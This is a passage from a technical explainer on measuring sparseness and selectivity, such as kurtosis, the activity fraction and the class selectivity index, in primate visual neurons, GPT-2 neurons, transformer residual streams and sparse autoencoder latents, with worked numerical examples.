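| E: 10 to five images from five classes | 0.005 | 195 |

Units A and C have activity fractions at opposite extremes but the same K. Each gives one response to a tenth of the images and a lower response to the rest. The formula for K subtracts the mean, which removes C's constant 10, and divides by σ⁴, which removes the difference in scale. For the same reason, a unit that gives 100 to ten of 1,000 images and any smaller constant to the others always has a K of 95, whereas its S and Gini index fall as the constant rises.

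Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, point out that subtracting a neuron's spontaneous firing rate cannot change its kurtosis. The choice of whether to subtract it, which moved one of Rolls and Tovee's neurons from 0.81 to 0.21 on the activity fraction, therefore doesn't affect K unless the researcher then clips negative values to zero.

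A and C tie only when they are free of noise. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers A's K only from 5.1 to 4.1, but lowers C's to 0.03. K is therefore unaffected by a constant baseline but falls when the signal is small relative to other variation, and the next layer would be affected in roughly the same way.

### Either side of the mean

K does not distinguish rare high values from rare low ones. The reversed version of unit A, which is silent only for class 1, also has a K of 5.1, although its S is only 0.10. This makes K useful for finding any unit that singles out a small group of inputs, but flawed for finding units that are usually silent. Skewness, the mean cubed deviation from the mean divided by σ³, does distinguish the two units, since it is 2.7 for A and −2.7 for the reversed unit.

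For on-off units, K is lowest, at −2, when the unit is active for exactly half of the inputs, and it rises again as the active share grows beyond half. K fails three of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria for a sparseness measure. It fails rising tide because adding the same amount to every response does not change K. It fails Robin Hood because −2 is the lowest K any list of numbers can have, so moving some response from an active input to a silent one raises the K of a half-active unit when it should lower it. It fails babies because adding silent inputs to a unit active for 90 percent of the test set lowers K until the active share reaches half. K meets the other three criteria, which are scaling, cloning and Bill Gates.

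### Test-set size and rare features

If a unit responds to only one of n inputs, then p is 1/n and K is n − 5 + 1/(n − 1), the highest K possible for any n numbers. This is about 95 for 100 images and 99,995 for 100,000 images. As n increases, the activity fraction's minimum of 1/n soon becomes negligible, while the maximum K keeps growing.

The estimate is also unstable for features that rarely occur. Suppose a unit responds with equal strength to one in every thousand images in a very large collection and not at all to the rest, so that its true K is 995. A random sample of 1,000 images has a 37 percent chance of containing no active images, which leaves K undefined because the variance is zero. It has a 37 percent chance of containing one active image, which gives a K of 995, and an 18 percent chance of containing two, which gives 495. S would be 1.000 with one active image and 0.999 with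 two. Estimating K to within about 10 percent takes around 100 active images, or a sample of about 100,000.

Another problem with graded responses is that a single value can determine K. If one of the 900 images that unit A does not respond to produced a response of 100, A's K would rise from 5.1 to about 270, and that image would supply 99 percent of the sum of fourth powers. S would rise only from 0.90 to 0.94. A labelling error or a corrupted image could easily produce a high K in this way, so it makes sense to look at the inputs behind a very high K before interpreting it.

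Sample size also affects kurtosis in brain recordings. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of 4 to 800 images and found that the average kurtosis of single neurons rose with the number of images, because small subsets tend to miss the rare strong responses. They also changed the mix of images in a set of 806. Duplicating 100 images from the most effective quarter for each neuron lowered mean kurtosis from 3.50 to 2.47, while duplicating images from the least effective quarter raised it only to 3.65. They describe these effects as modest, but a drop of almost 30 percent is enough to matter when comparing two papers that used different image sets.

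### Kurtosis or tuning width

Lehky, Sejnowski and Desimone (2005), in *Selectivity and sparseness in the responses of striate complex cells*, studied complex cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge at a preferred angle across a range of positions. They measured each cell's responses to a large set of images and summarised the shape of the response distribution by its kurtosis or its entropy, which they call non-parametric selectivity. Parametric selectivity describes how narrowly a cell is tuned along a chosen scale, such as the angle of an edge.

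Tuning width and K can disagree because K also depends on what the images contain. A cell that fires at a fixed rate for edges within an 18-degree range and is otherwise silent has a tuning width of 18 degrees whatever images it is shown. If the edges in the images are spread evenly over all 180 degrees, the cell is active for a tenth of them and its K is 5.1. If 30 percent of the edges fall within its range, as might happen with photographs of buildings and a cell that prefers vertical edges, K is −1.2. If only 2 percent do, K is 45.

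Entropy measures how evenly the responses are spread across bins of response level. For lists with only two values, it is 0.47 bits for units A and C, 0.72 for D, and 0.05 for B and E, with lower values meaning more selective. Like K, it does not depend on the baseline, or on whether the rare level is the high one or the low one. One extreme response affects entropy much less than it affects K, because entropy does not raise deviations to the fourth power. But the researcher has to choose the bin width, and with few images most bins will be empty.

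### Can kurtosis score firing rates?

A standard objection to using kurtosis for neurons is that it suits distributions that are symmetric about zero. The output of a linear filter is roughly symmetric in this way, so a high K means that it is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. Firing rates cannot be negative, and a neuron firing near its mean rate is not necessarily silent. The activity fraction ranks on-off neurons that are active for 10, 50 and 90 percent of the images in that order, while K is 5.1 for the first and last and −2 for the second.

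One way to fix this is to give each response a random sign, which makes the distribution symmetric, and then compute K. For an on-off unit the result is 1/p − 3, so the three neurons get 7, −1 and −1.9, the order most people would want. However, the score again depends on the baseline, and unit C drops to −2.0 while A has 7.

The objection seems less serious for the firing rates that researchers record. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues fitted seven standard distributions to each neuron's positive firing rates, and the gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a single peak, fitted best by a small margin. For any gamma distribution, K is six times CV². The activity fraction also depends only on CV, so the two scores rank gamma-distributed neurons identically. The median fitted shape in their data corresponds to a K of 2.0, and the median K they measured directly was 1.88. The gamma distribution did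 not fit very accurately, so this agreement is only approximate, but it suggests that K is a reasonable measure for neurons with graded, mostly excitatory responses and a poor one for units that switch between two levels.

Researchers have also applied kurtosis to artificial units. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response*, a study of a model of the visual system, computes excess kurtosis from each model unit's responses to all stimuli, citing the measure's use in experimental neuroscience as the reason.

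### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Kurtosis appeals to people who study language models because mixing tends to remove heavy tails. If a unit sums k independent signals with the same distribution, its K is 1/k times the K of one signal. For example, a signal that is active on a tenth of the inputs has a K of 5.1, and the sum of ten such independent signals has a K of 0.51. A unit that responds a little to very many things should therefore have a nearly normal distribution of responses, and a heavy tail is a sign that a few rare things drive it.

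Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five copies of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activation over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). To find neurons with close counterparts in the other copies, they took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models, averaged the four values, and subtracted the same average for random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, as it was for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model.

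The universal neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis. Their values were usually negative but occasionally very positive, as Gurnee and colleagues say one would expect of a monosemantic neuron, one that responds to a single concept. The other neurons usually had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a normal distribution (Gurnee and colleagues do not subtract 3 from kurtosis). They also have evidence besides kurtosis. When they examined universal neurons individually, they found that most had a clear interpretation, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma.

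They measured kurtosis on the weighted sum that enters each neuron's activation function, not on the function's output. This matters because the function changes the distribution's shape. If the sum follows a normal curve centred on zero, K is 0 before a rectifier and about 2.4 after it. Someone who scored rectified outputs against a baseline of 0 would therefore find heavy tails even in units that had learned nothing.

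There are two reasons to be careful about reading high kurtosis as a sign that a unit responds to one concept. First, some of the association may come from how Gurnee and colleagues selected the neurons. Correlation gives large deviations a lot of weight, so two heavy-tailed neurons can pass the threshold by both responding very strongly to a few of the same inputs. Second, and more generally, K depends on how rare the concepts are as well as how many there are. A unit that adds up ten unrelated signals, each active for one input in a thousand, has a K of about 100, while a unit devoted to one concept that appears in a tenth of all inputs has a K of only 5.1. Unit E shows the same problem on a smaller scale, since it responds to five images from five classes but ties with B at 195.

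### Kurtosis across one activation vector

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied the same formula to the residual stream. Most language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis of each token's list and averaged over many tokens. Each list is a row of the response matrix, so their figure is not a score for any single unit.

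The question was whether the individual positions in the list, its coordinates, have any special role. In theory they should not, because the layers read and write through matrices, so rotating the whole list and adjusting the matrices to match would give exactly the same model. If the coordinates are arbitrary, each feature should lie in a random direction. The components of a random direction in a space with many dimensions behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal. The average kurtosis, without subtracting 3, should therefore be 3.

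In a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis of the residual stream was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3, which is a good check that the metric works as intended. Replacing the normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike did not remove the heavy tails. A model trained with layers that computed in one set of coordinates and stored their results in a randomly rotated set performed as well as the original. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, and the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates where the layers computed.

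Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately, was the cause, but they did not claim to have proved it. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports a direct test on models with 12 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed close to 0 with stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale updates this way. The models were small, but the result fits the earlier ones well.

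A high value here doesn't show that the coordinates are meaningful, because a few outliers can produce it. If 1,279 numbers follow a standard normal curve and one more is 20, K is about 74. A value of 3 doesn't prove that the coordinates are arbitrary either. Elhage and colleagues note that features with normally distributed activations would also produce it, though they consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be rare.

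### Uses since 2025

Recent papers compute kurtosis over different sets of values. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses it, along with skewness and a standard normality test, to check how closely neuron activations in GPT-2 and a Llama model follow a normal distribution.

*CRANE* (2026) uses kurtosis to look for neurons that a multilingual model needs for one particular language. For each neuron and language, it scores the neuron's relevance, an estimate of how much the neuron matters to the model's output, on many inputs. It computes the kurtosis of these scores for each language, compares the languages, and selects neurons whose kurtosis is above a threshold after normalising within each layer. The reasoning is that a neuron the model needs for a language will have more concentrated or heavy-tailed relevance in that language. This could miss some of those neurons. A neuron that matters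 about equally for every French sentence would have a low kurtosis on French, while one that matters for only three French sentences would have a very high one. Comparing languages does not solve this, because the kurtosis within each language is still higher for neurons that matter on only a few inputs.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applies kurtosis to a neuron's weights, which requires no input text. Multiplying the weights with which the neuron writes to the residual stream by the model's output matrix gives one number per vocabulary token, a measure of how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. High kurtosis means that the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest.

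They tested whether neurons that respond to one concept tend to have high scores, using neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts in two open language models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept neuron scored higher than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama, and higher than 95% in OLMo. The difference is clear, but the score alone would not reliably identify concept neurons, because one in ten random Llama neurons scores above the typical concept neuron and a layer has far more ordinary neurons than known concept neurons. Some of the high-scoring random neurons may also represent a single concept that nobody has identified.

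Avrahamy and colleagues then used kurtosis to split a neuron into several parts, with a method they call ROTATE. It searches for a direction close to the neuron's weights that has a higher kurtosis over the vocabulary, masks the tokens responsible, and searches again. To check a part, they had a language model write texts that matched a description of it and texts that did not, and tested whether the matching texts activated the neuron more strongly. Between 46 and 71 percent of the parts passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33 to 49 percent for parts taken from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline.

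ROTATE's results depend on more than kurtosis. Some tokens that the model rarely saw in training have extremely long vectors, and the search tended to end up at them, so Avrahamy and colleagues had to mask them beforehand. This is the outlier problem again, caused by tokens instead of images. They also tried FastICA, an older method that looks for directions with high kurtosis, on Gemma-2, where it did no better than chance. ROTATE also penalises directions that move away from the neuron's original weights, and this penalty probably accounts for part of its success.

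## Sparseness of one unit over many inputs and of many units on one input

Any concentration score can be computed down the columns of a response matrix to measure lifetime sparseness, or along the rows to measure population sparseness. Gurnee and colleagues computed kurtosis down the columns, which gives one value per neuron, while Elhage and colleagues computed it along the rows, which gives one value per token.

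According to *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009), lifetime sparseness is relevant to how much energy a set of neurons uses, while arguments about coding efficiency and memory depend on population sparseness, because they assume that each stimulus activates a small and distinct group of cells. However, experimenters who record from one neuron at a time collect its responses to many stimuli, which give lifetime sparseness. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues point out that earlier papers seemed to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

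### Two small matrices

Suppose four units receive the same four inputs, and only unit 1 ever responds. S, the rescaled activity fraction, is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one response is nonzero.

| One-unit matrix | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | S along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
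| Input 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S down the column | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | |

Each row has a mean of 2.5 and a mean square of 25, so its activity fraction is 6.25 / 25 = 0.25, the lowest value possible with four units, and its population S is 1. Unit 1 gives the same response to every input, so its lifetime S is 0. The responses carry no information about which input occurred, even though population sparseness is at its maximum.

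Now suppose that all four units respond to input 1 and to nothing else.

| One-input matrix | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | S along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| S down the column | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Here every unit is perfectly selective, but population S is 0 in the only row where it is defined. If each unit instead responded to a different input, S would be 1 in both directions. Most people mean this second arrangement when they call a code sparse, but a high score in one direction doesn't establish it.

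The five example units show the same effect in a less extreme form. Treated as a network, they have an average lifetime S of 0.74, which unit C lowers by responding to every image. At least 795 of the 1,000 images activate only C, so the population S for those images is 1, and the average over all images is about 0.92. Most of the population sparseness therefore comes from the least selective unit. Removing C raises average lifetime S to 0.92 and lowers average population S to roughly 0.83, taken over the 200 or so images that still activate a unit.

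### Units that never respond

The formula for S divides the squared mean by the mean square, so a silent unit gives 0/0. Hoyer sparseness, the Gini index and kurtosis also give 0/0 for a silent unit. Researchers have to choose how to score silent units, and the choice can determine the average. In the one-unit matrix, average lifetime S is 0 if the silent units are left out and 0.75 if each gets the maximum score of 1. In a layer where 900 of 1,000 units are silent and the others have an average S of 0.6, the two averages are 0.6 and 0.96.

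Silent rows cause the same problem. Berkes and colleagues recorded from small groups of neurons in bins of 10 or 25 milliseconds and discarded bins without activity when they computed population S. They also computed activity sparseness, the share of units whose activity does not exceed a threshold. A silent bin has an activity sparseness of 1, the maximum. Lifetime S includes silent bins as zeros, which raise it. So a change that made whole groups of neurons fall silent together would raise lifetime S and activity sparseness, but population S would exclude the silent bins.

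The share of units that respond to at least one input is easy to confuse with population sparseness, but it is a separate quantity. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* compares neurons during active looking and during flashed images. A larger share of neurons responded significantly during active looking, and lifetime sparseness was also higher. Both can happen because more neurons can respond to at least one stimulus while each responds to fewer stimuli. The paper notes that the results seem contradictory only if one mistakes the share of responsive neurons for population sparseness.

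### When the two averages must agree

If every response is either 0 or one fixed value h, the activity fraction of a column is the share of inputs that activate the unit, and the activity fraction of a row is the share of units that the input activates. The average over all columns and the average over all rows both equal the share of the matrix's cells that are active, so they agree however the active cells are arranged. In the one-unit matrix, each row has an activity fraction of 0.25, and the columns have 1, 0, 0 and 0, which also average 0.25.

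This equality holds only if silent units and silent inputs count as an activity fraction of 0. Leaving out the silent units changes the column average from 0.25 to 1. The equality also fails if the units have different "on" values, or if the score is not linear in a, as with Hoyer sparseness, which depends on the square root of a. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* computes S in both directions for artificial units and describes the two versions as the proportion of units active for a stimulus and the proportion of stimuli that activate a unit. For on-off units, S falls as these proportions rise. For graded units, S does not correspond to either proportion, so the descriptions can mislead.

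Graded responses with unequal average rates separate the two measures in a predictable way. Suppose that unit j responds with mⱼ × u, where mⱼ is its own mean and u varies from input to input with a mean of 1 and a mean square of q. Its lifetime activity fraction is 1/q, whatever its mean. If there are many units and they vary independently, a row has a mean equal to the average of the mⱼ and a mean square equal to q times the average of the mⱼ². So

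population a ≈ lifetime a × (mean of mⱼ)² / (mean of mⱼ²)

The last factor is the activity fraction of the units' mean rates. It is 1 if all units have the same mean and lower otherwise, so unequal means can only make the population look sparser than its units. For example, units with exponential responses have a lifetime a of 0.5. If half of them have a mean rate of 1 and the other half a mean rate of 9, the factor is 25/41, or 0.61, and the population a is about 0.30. Converted to S, this is 0.50 for each unit and 0.70 for the population. The reverse happens if some inputs drive all units harder than other inputs do, which lowers the lifetime a of every unit but leaves the a of each row unchanged.

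Neuroscientists call a population ergodic when its lifetime and population statistics are the same. Berkes and colleagues give statistical independence between units as the condition for this, while Lehky, Kiani and colleagues give identical response distributions. For graded responses, neither condition is enough alone. Independent units can have different means, and four units that always respond together can have identical distributions, as in the one-input matrix. If the units are both independent and identically distributed, every row and every column is a sample from the same distribution, and the two averages agree apart from the effect of sample size.

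### Filters applied to photographs

Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) tested whether lifetime and population sparseness are correlated in several image-coding schemes loosely modelled on biology. They measured the lifetime kurtosis of each scheme's units and used three measures of population sparseness: kurtosis across units for each image, the activity fraction and activity sparseness. The three population measures agreed closely with one another, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness.

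Some of the schemes used filters resembling Gabor functions, small striped patches that respond to an edge at one position and angle, much like neurons in V1. These filters had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness, although many researchers had assumed that their high lifetime kurtosis implied a sparse population code. Principal-component filters had the highest population sparseness, which surprised Willmore and Tolhurst. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies most, ordered from largest variance to smallest.

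The ordering by variance probably explains the result. In photographs, the first few components vary far more than the rest, so the same few filters give the largest outputs for almost every image. Suppose one filter's outputs follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the outputs of 99 others follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. This is the one-unit matrix with some noise added. Every filter has a lifetime K of 0, but on a typical image, where the first filter outputs 10, the K across the 100 filters is about 22.

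### Recordings from inferotemporal cortex

Lehky, Kiani and colleagues scored their matrix of responses from 674 neurons to 806 photographs both by neuron and by photograph. They showed each photograph for about a tenth of a second and kept every neuron that stayed isolated on the electrode, whether or not it was selective. The table gives medians over neurons for the lifetime scores and over photographs for the population scores. For the last column, they divided each neuron's responses by its mean rate before scoring the rows.

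| Score | Lifetime | Population | Population, mean rates equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| S | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| One minus the ratio of mean to peak response, rescaled | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Population sparseness is higher than lifetime sparseness on every score, but the share of the gap due to unequal mean rates depends on the score. Equalising the mean rates removes about three quarters of the gap on S, roughly as the formula for unequal means suggests, but about a fifth on kurtosis. The exact size of the remaining kurtosis gap is uncertain because the paper reports a mean of 5.31 and a median of 7.98 for the equalised population, which are hard to reconcile. Both are above the corresponding lifetime values.

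To find out what caused the rest of the gap, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues divided each neuron's responses by their standard deviation instead of their mean. Population kurtosis then dropped below lifetime kurtosis. Removing the 10 percent of neurons with the highest lifetime kurtosis hardly affected population sparseness, but removing the 10 percent with the widest range of firing rates lowered it a great deal. That fits the heavy weight that kurtosis gives to extreme values. A simulated population of neurons with different response distributions reproduced the gap, while one in which every neuron had the same distribution gave two scores within 2 percent of each other.

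Franco and colleagues (2007) concluded from 44 neurons and 20 images that lifetime and population sparseness in the inferotemporal cortex were the same, meaning that the population was ergodic. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues, who found a gap between the two scores, attribute the disagreement mainly to sample size. In small random subsets of their own data, the gap shrank and the standard errors grew. Sample size seems enough to explain the disagreement, but they also used different images and briefer presentations, and the comparison does not separate these factors.

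They recorded neurons one at a time, so the rows of their matrix combine responses from different sessions and leave out noise correlations between neighbouring neurons. In their simulations, a noise correlation of 0.05, which they thought realistic for neurons this far apart, lowered population sparseness by 1.8 percent, and a correlation of 0.2 lowered it by 6.7 percent, both far too little to close the gap.

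Lehky, Kiani and colleagues also took the matrix as evidence against grandmother-cell coding. On average, a neuron's second-largest response was 89 percent of its largest, and the second most active neuron for a photograph fired at 80 percent of the rate of the most active one. Only the 80 percent figure is strong evidence. A grandmother cell should respond about equally to two pictures of the same grandmother, so we would expect its two largest responses to be close if the set contains similar objects.

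### The same neurons every time

A population can also have a high sparseness score because the same few neurons are the most active for every stimulus. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call this pseudosparseness. They measure it by the average correlation between the rows of the response matrix. This average is 1 when every stimulus produces the same pattern across neurons, as in the one-unit matrix, and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Population kurtosis was 1.705 both in a simulated population with unrelated patterns and in one with identical patterns.

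They then computed the index for 12 existing sets of macaque recordings, from V1 to the frontal cortex, and found values between 0.59 and 0.98. Across the 66 neurons recorded in one monkey's V1, each neuron's average responses to striped gratings and to natural images had a correlation of 0.987, so the neurons that fired most for one kind of stimulus also fired most for the other. In a model with overlapping receptive fields, differences in the neurons' baseline activity affected the index most. Removing those differences reduced it from 0.737 to 0.328.

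Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno conclude that some published reports of sparse coding may describe pseudosparse coding instead, and that such populations carry less information than researchers had supposed. The first conclusion follows from their data. The second is less certain, because adding a different constant to each column, like the constant in unit C's responses, raises the correlation between rows without making any two stimuli harder to tell apart. An index of 0.98 is therefore consistent with both a useless code and a good code with uneven baselines. The good code has larger differences between rows relative to the noise.

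Recording many neurons at once allows population sparseness to be measured directly instead of inferred from single cells. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports such recordings from awake macaques shown a large set of natural images. About 0.5 percent of the neurons responded above half of the maximum at any one time, and population sparseness was comparable to lifetime sparseness. The 0.5 percent cannot be compared with a value of S, because few responses exceed half of the maximum even when responses are fairly broad. For example, 1,000 responses drawn from an exponential distribution have an S of about 0.5, but only about 2.4 percent of them exceed half of the largest one.

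### Does the visual cortex maximise sparseness?

Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011), in *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, identified three assumptions behind much of the work on sparse codes: that a code with high lifetime sparseness needs few spikes, that such a code is also sparse across the population, and that the brain maximises lifetime sparseness.

Willmore and colleagues rejected the assumption about spikes because lifetime sparseness does not depend on the number of spikes. They also showed that lifetime and population sparseness need not be correlated. To test whether the brain maximises lifetime sparseness, they measured it in V1, V2 and V4, three successive stages of the macaque visual system, while presenting natural images. It did not increase from one stage to the next. Exponential distributions described the firing rates well, and rates during a demanding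 visual task were higher than theoretical estimates based on the energy available. An exponential distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution of non-negative values with a given mean, so they suggest that neurons maximise information for a limited average rate, with moderate sparseness as a by-product.

Berkes and colleagues measured how sparseness changes, which avoided the question of how sparse is sparse enough. Their sparse coding model, trained on patches of natural images, became sparser with learning on all three measures: lifetime S, population S and activity sparseness. They then recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, at ages from eye opening (about 29 days) to adulthood (151 days), while the animals watched scenes from a film. But in the ferrets all three measures fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime S, −0.75 for population S and −0.79 for activity sparseness.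 Over the same period, the neurons' activity became more interdependent.

In three adult rats watching a film of a walk in the woods, the sparseness measures rose as anaesthesia deepened. Berkes and colleagues had predicted that they would fall, because anaesthesia weakens the connections within the cortex that would let neurons compete to represent an image. They concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness.

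Part of the rise in S under anaesthesia may reflect the fall in firing rates rather than a change in the code, because S depends on firing rate when the bins are short. If a neuron fires at random at a constant rate of λ spikes per bin, the variance of its spike count equals its mean, and its activity fraction is λ²/(λ² + λ), or λ/(1 + λ). With 25-millisecond bins, a neuron firing at 8 spikes per second has a λ of 0.2 and an S of 0.83, while one firing at 4 spikes per second has an S of 0.91, though neither is selective for anything. Berkes and colleagues defend a measure that is sensitive to the overall rate because energy use also depends on it, which is reasonable for lifetime sparseness but less so for claims about coding.

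Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, answered the ferret result with a model in which each neuron adjusts its firing threshold until its long-run average rate reaches a set target. With high initial thresholds and strong initial inhibition between neurons, the model began sparser than its target allowed, and all three measures fell as it learned. With lower thresholds and weaker inhibition at the start, the measures rose. Both versions ended with similar sparseness and with filters that resembled those of V1 neurons. Sparseness could also rise or fall in an older, widely used sparse-coding model, depending on its starting point. The fall in ferrets therefore does not rule out sparse coding, but neither a rise nor a fall gives much support to a theory that permits both. The reply is less relevant to the rats,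 which were adults in every condition.

### Active latents per token and firing density

A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model produces a response matrix with one row per token and one column per latent. The number of latents active on a token, often written L0, is the number of non-zero entries in that token's row, and it measures population sparseness. A latent's firing density is the share of tokens on which it is active, or the fraction of non-zero entries in its column, and it measures lifetime sparseness.

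The firing densities of all latents add up to the average L0, because both statistics count the same entries. With 10,000 latents and an average of 50 active per token, the average density must be 0.5 percent, but the individual densities can still take almost any value.

| Autoencoder | Always-on latents | Dead latents | Other latents | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0 | 10,000 at 0.5% | 50 |
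| Mixed | 20 | 4,000 | 5,980 at about 0.5% | 50 |
| Degenerate | 50 | 9,950 | 0 | 50 |

A dead latent never activates. The degenerate autoencoder is a larger version of the one-unit matrix, with excellent population sparseness and no selectivity.

A common way to keep few latents active is to add a training penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations on each token. Averaged over tokens, this penalizes the total of the whole matrix, regardless of which columns the activations are in. Another method keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This limits each row to k nonzero activations but doesn't limit how many fall in any one column.

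The need to reconstruct the language model's activations well keeps an autoencoder from using the same fifty latents on every token. Those latents could describe only fifty directions, so they could do no better than the first fifty principal components. An autoencoder that uses a different fifty for each token can do much better with the same L0. But the need for good reconstruction doesn't remove every always-on latent. If the model's activations vary a lot along some direction on almost every token, a latent for that direction improves the reconstruction throughout and may be worth keeping despite the loss of sparseness.

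Enforcing sparseness on each input does not revive dead latents. If a latent's weighted sum is below zero on every token, the rectifier outputs zero, small changes to the latent's weights have no effect on the output, and training gives it no signal to change. A penalty on activations pushes all the sums down and so can create dead latents. If only the k largest activations are kept, a latent that never ranks among them also gets no signal. The usual remedies use each latent's activations over many inputs, for example by resetting latents that have been inactive for a long time.

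The thresholds in Zylberberg and DeWeese's model are a stricter remedy of this kind, since they hold every unit to a target average rate. Using the same target for every latent would work poorly in a language model, because concepts differ greatly in frequency. A latent for commas should be active far more often than one for a rare disease, and forcing equal densities would make the autoencoder more likely to split the common concept or merge the rare one with others.

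Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how many tokens the researcher checks. A latent that activates on one token in a million has a 5 percent chance of not activating on any of three million tokens. Any reported share of dead latents should therefore include the number of tokens checked.

Firing density counts weak and strong activations equally, but S does not. For non-negative activations, a latent's activity fraction equals its firing density multiplied by the activity fraction over its active tokens. A latent that is active on 1 percent of tokens, and whose nonzero activations are exponentially distributed, has an activity fraction of 0.5 percent. The difference is much larger for a latent with an activation of 100 on 1 percent of tokens and 0.1 on the rest, which has an S of 0.99 but a firing density of 100 percent. Which description is better depends on whether the activations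 of 0.1 affect the reconstruction.

Average density is L0 divided by the number of latents, so it adds nothing once those two numbers are known, but the spread of densities is worth publishing. The spread matters for neurons too, because a single average can't describe both those that respond rarely and those that respond often. *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex* (Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson, 2009) found that 12 of 89 neurons responded to fewer than 5 percent of natural images, while half responded to more than 25 percent.

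## The class selectivity index

The class selectivity index uses class labels, so it can separate units B and E, which tie on all the concentration scores. B scores 1.0 and E scores 0.38. Morcos and colleagues used the index to test whether a network depends more on its selective units than on its other units, and found little evidence that it does.

### From moving stripes to image classes

Physiologists often use a ratio to describe how strongly a neuron prefers one direction of movement. In *Enhancement and contextual modulation of visuospatial processing by thalamocollicular projections*, the researchers showed stripes drifting in 12 directions, subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing, and found the direction with the strongest response. They then compared it with the opposite direction:

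direction selectivity = (preferred − opposite) / (preferred + opposite)

A neuron that fires 30 spikes per second for movement to the right and 10 for movement to the left has a direction selectivity index of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. The orientation index has the same form but compares the response at the preferred angle with the response 90 degrees away.

Morcos and colleagues cite papers on direction tuning, motion perception and learned visual categories as their models. Their index replaces directions with classes, in four steps:

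1. Average the unit's activations over its feature map, to get one number per image. A fully connected unit already has one.
2. Average these numbers over the test images of each class, to get one mean per class.
3. Take the highest class mean, μ_max, and the average of all the other class means, μ_rest.
4. Compute (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) give the same steps in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*. Gale and colleagues, who call the index CCMAS (class-conditional mean activation selectivity), describe a comparison with the mean of all other activations. The two versions agree when the classes are the same size. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different score, based on the class labels of the images that activate a unit most.

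Averaging over the feature map can make a unit look class-selective just because objects of one class fill more of the map. Suppose a unit responds with 10 wherever it finds fur, and fur fills 40 percent of the map in pictures of bears but 10 percent in pictures of dogs. The class means are 4 and 1, so with only these two classes the index is 0.6, although the unit responds equally to both kinds of fur. Taking the maximum over the map instead would give an index of 0.

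### An index of one ratio

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by μ_max gives

index = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ), where ρ = μ_rest / μ_max

The index therefore depends only on the ratio of the top class mean to the average of the others. An index of 0.33 means the top class mean is twice as high, 0.5 means three times, 0.8 means nine times and 0.9 means 19 times. The scale is very compressed near the top, where 0.99 means 199 times.

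| Unit | Highest class mean | Average of the other class means | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 to all 100 images of class 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B: 10 to five images of class 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C: 11 to class 1, 10 to the rest | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |
| D: 10 to all images of classes 1 and 2 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| E: 10 to five images from five classes | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.38 |

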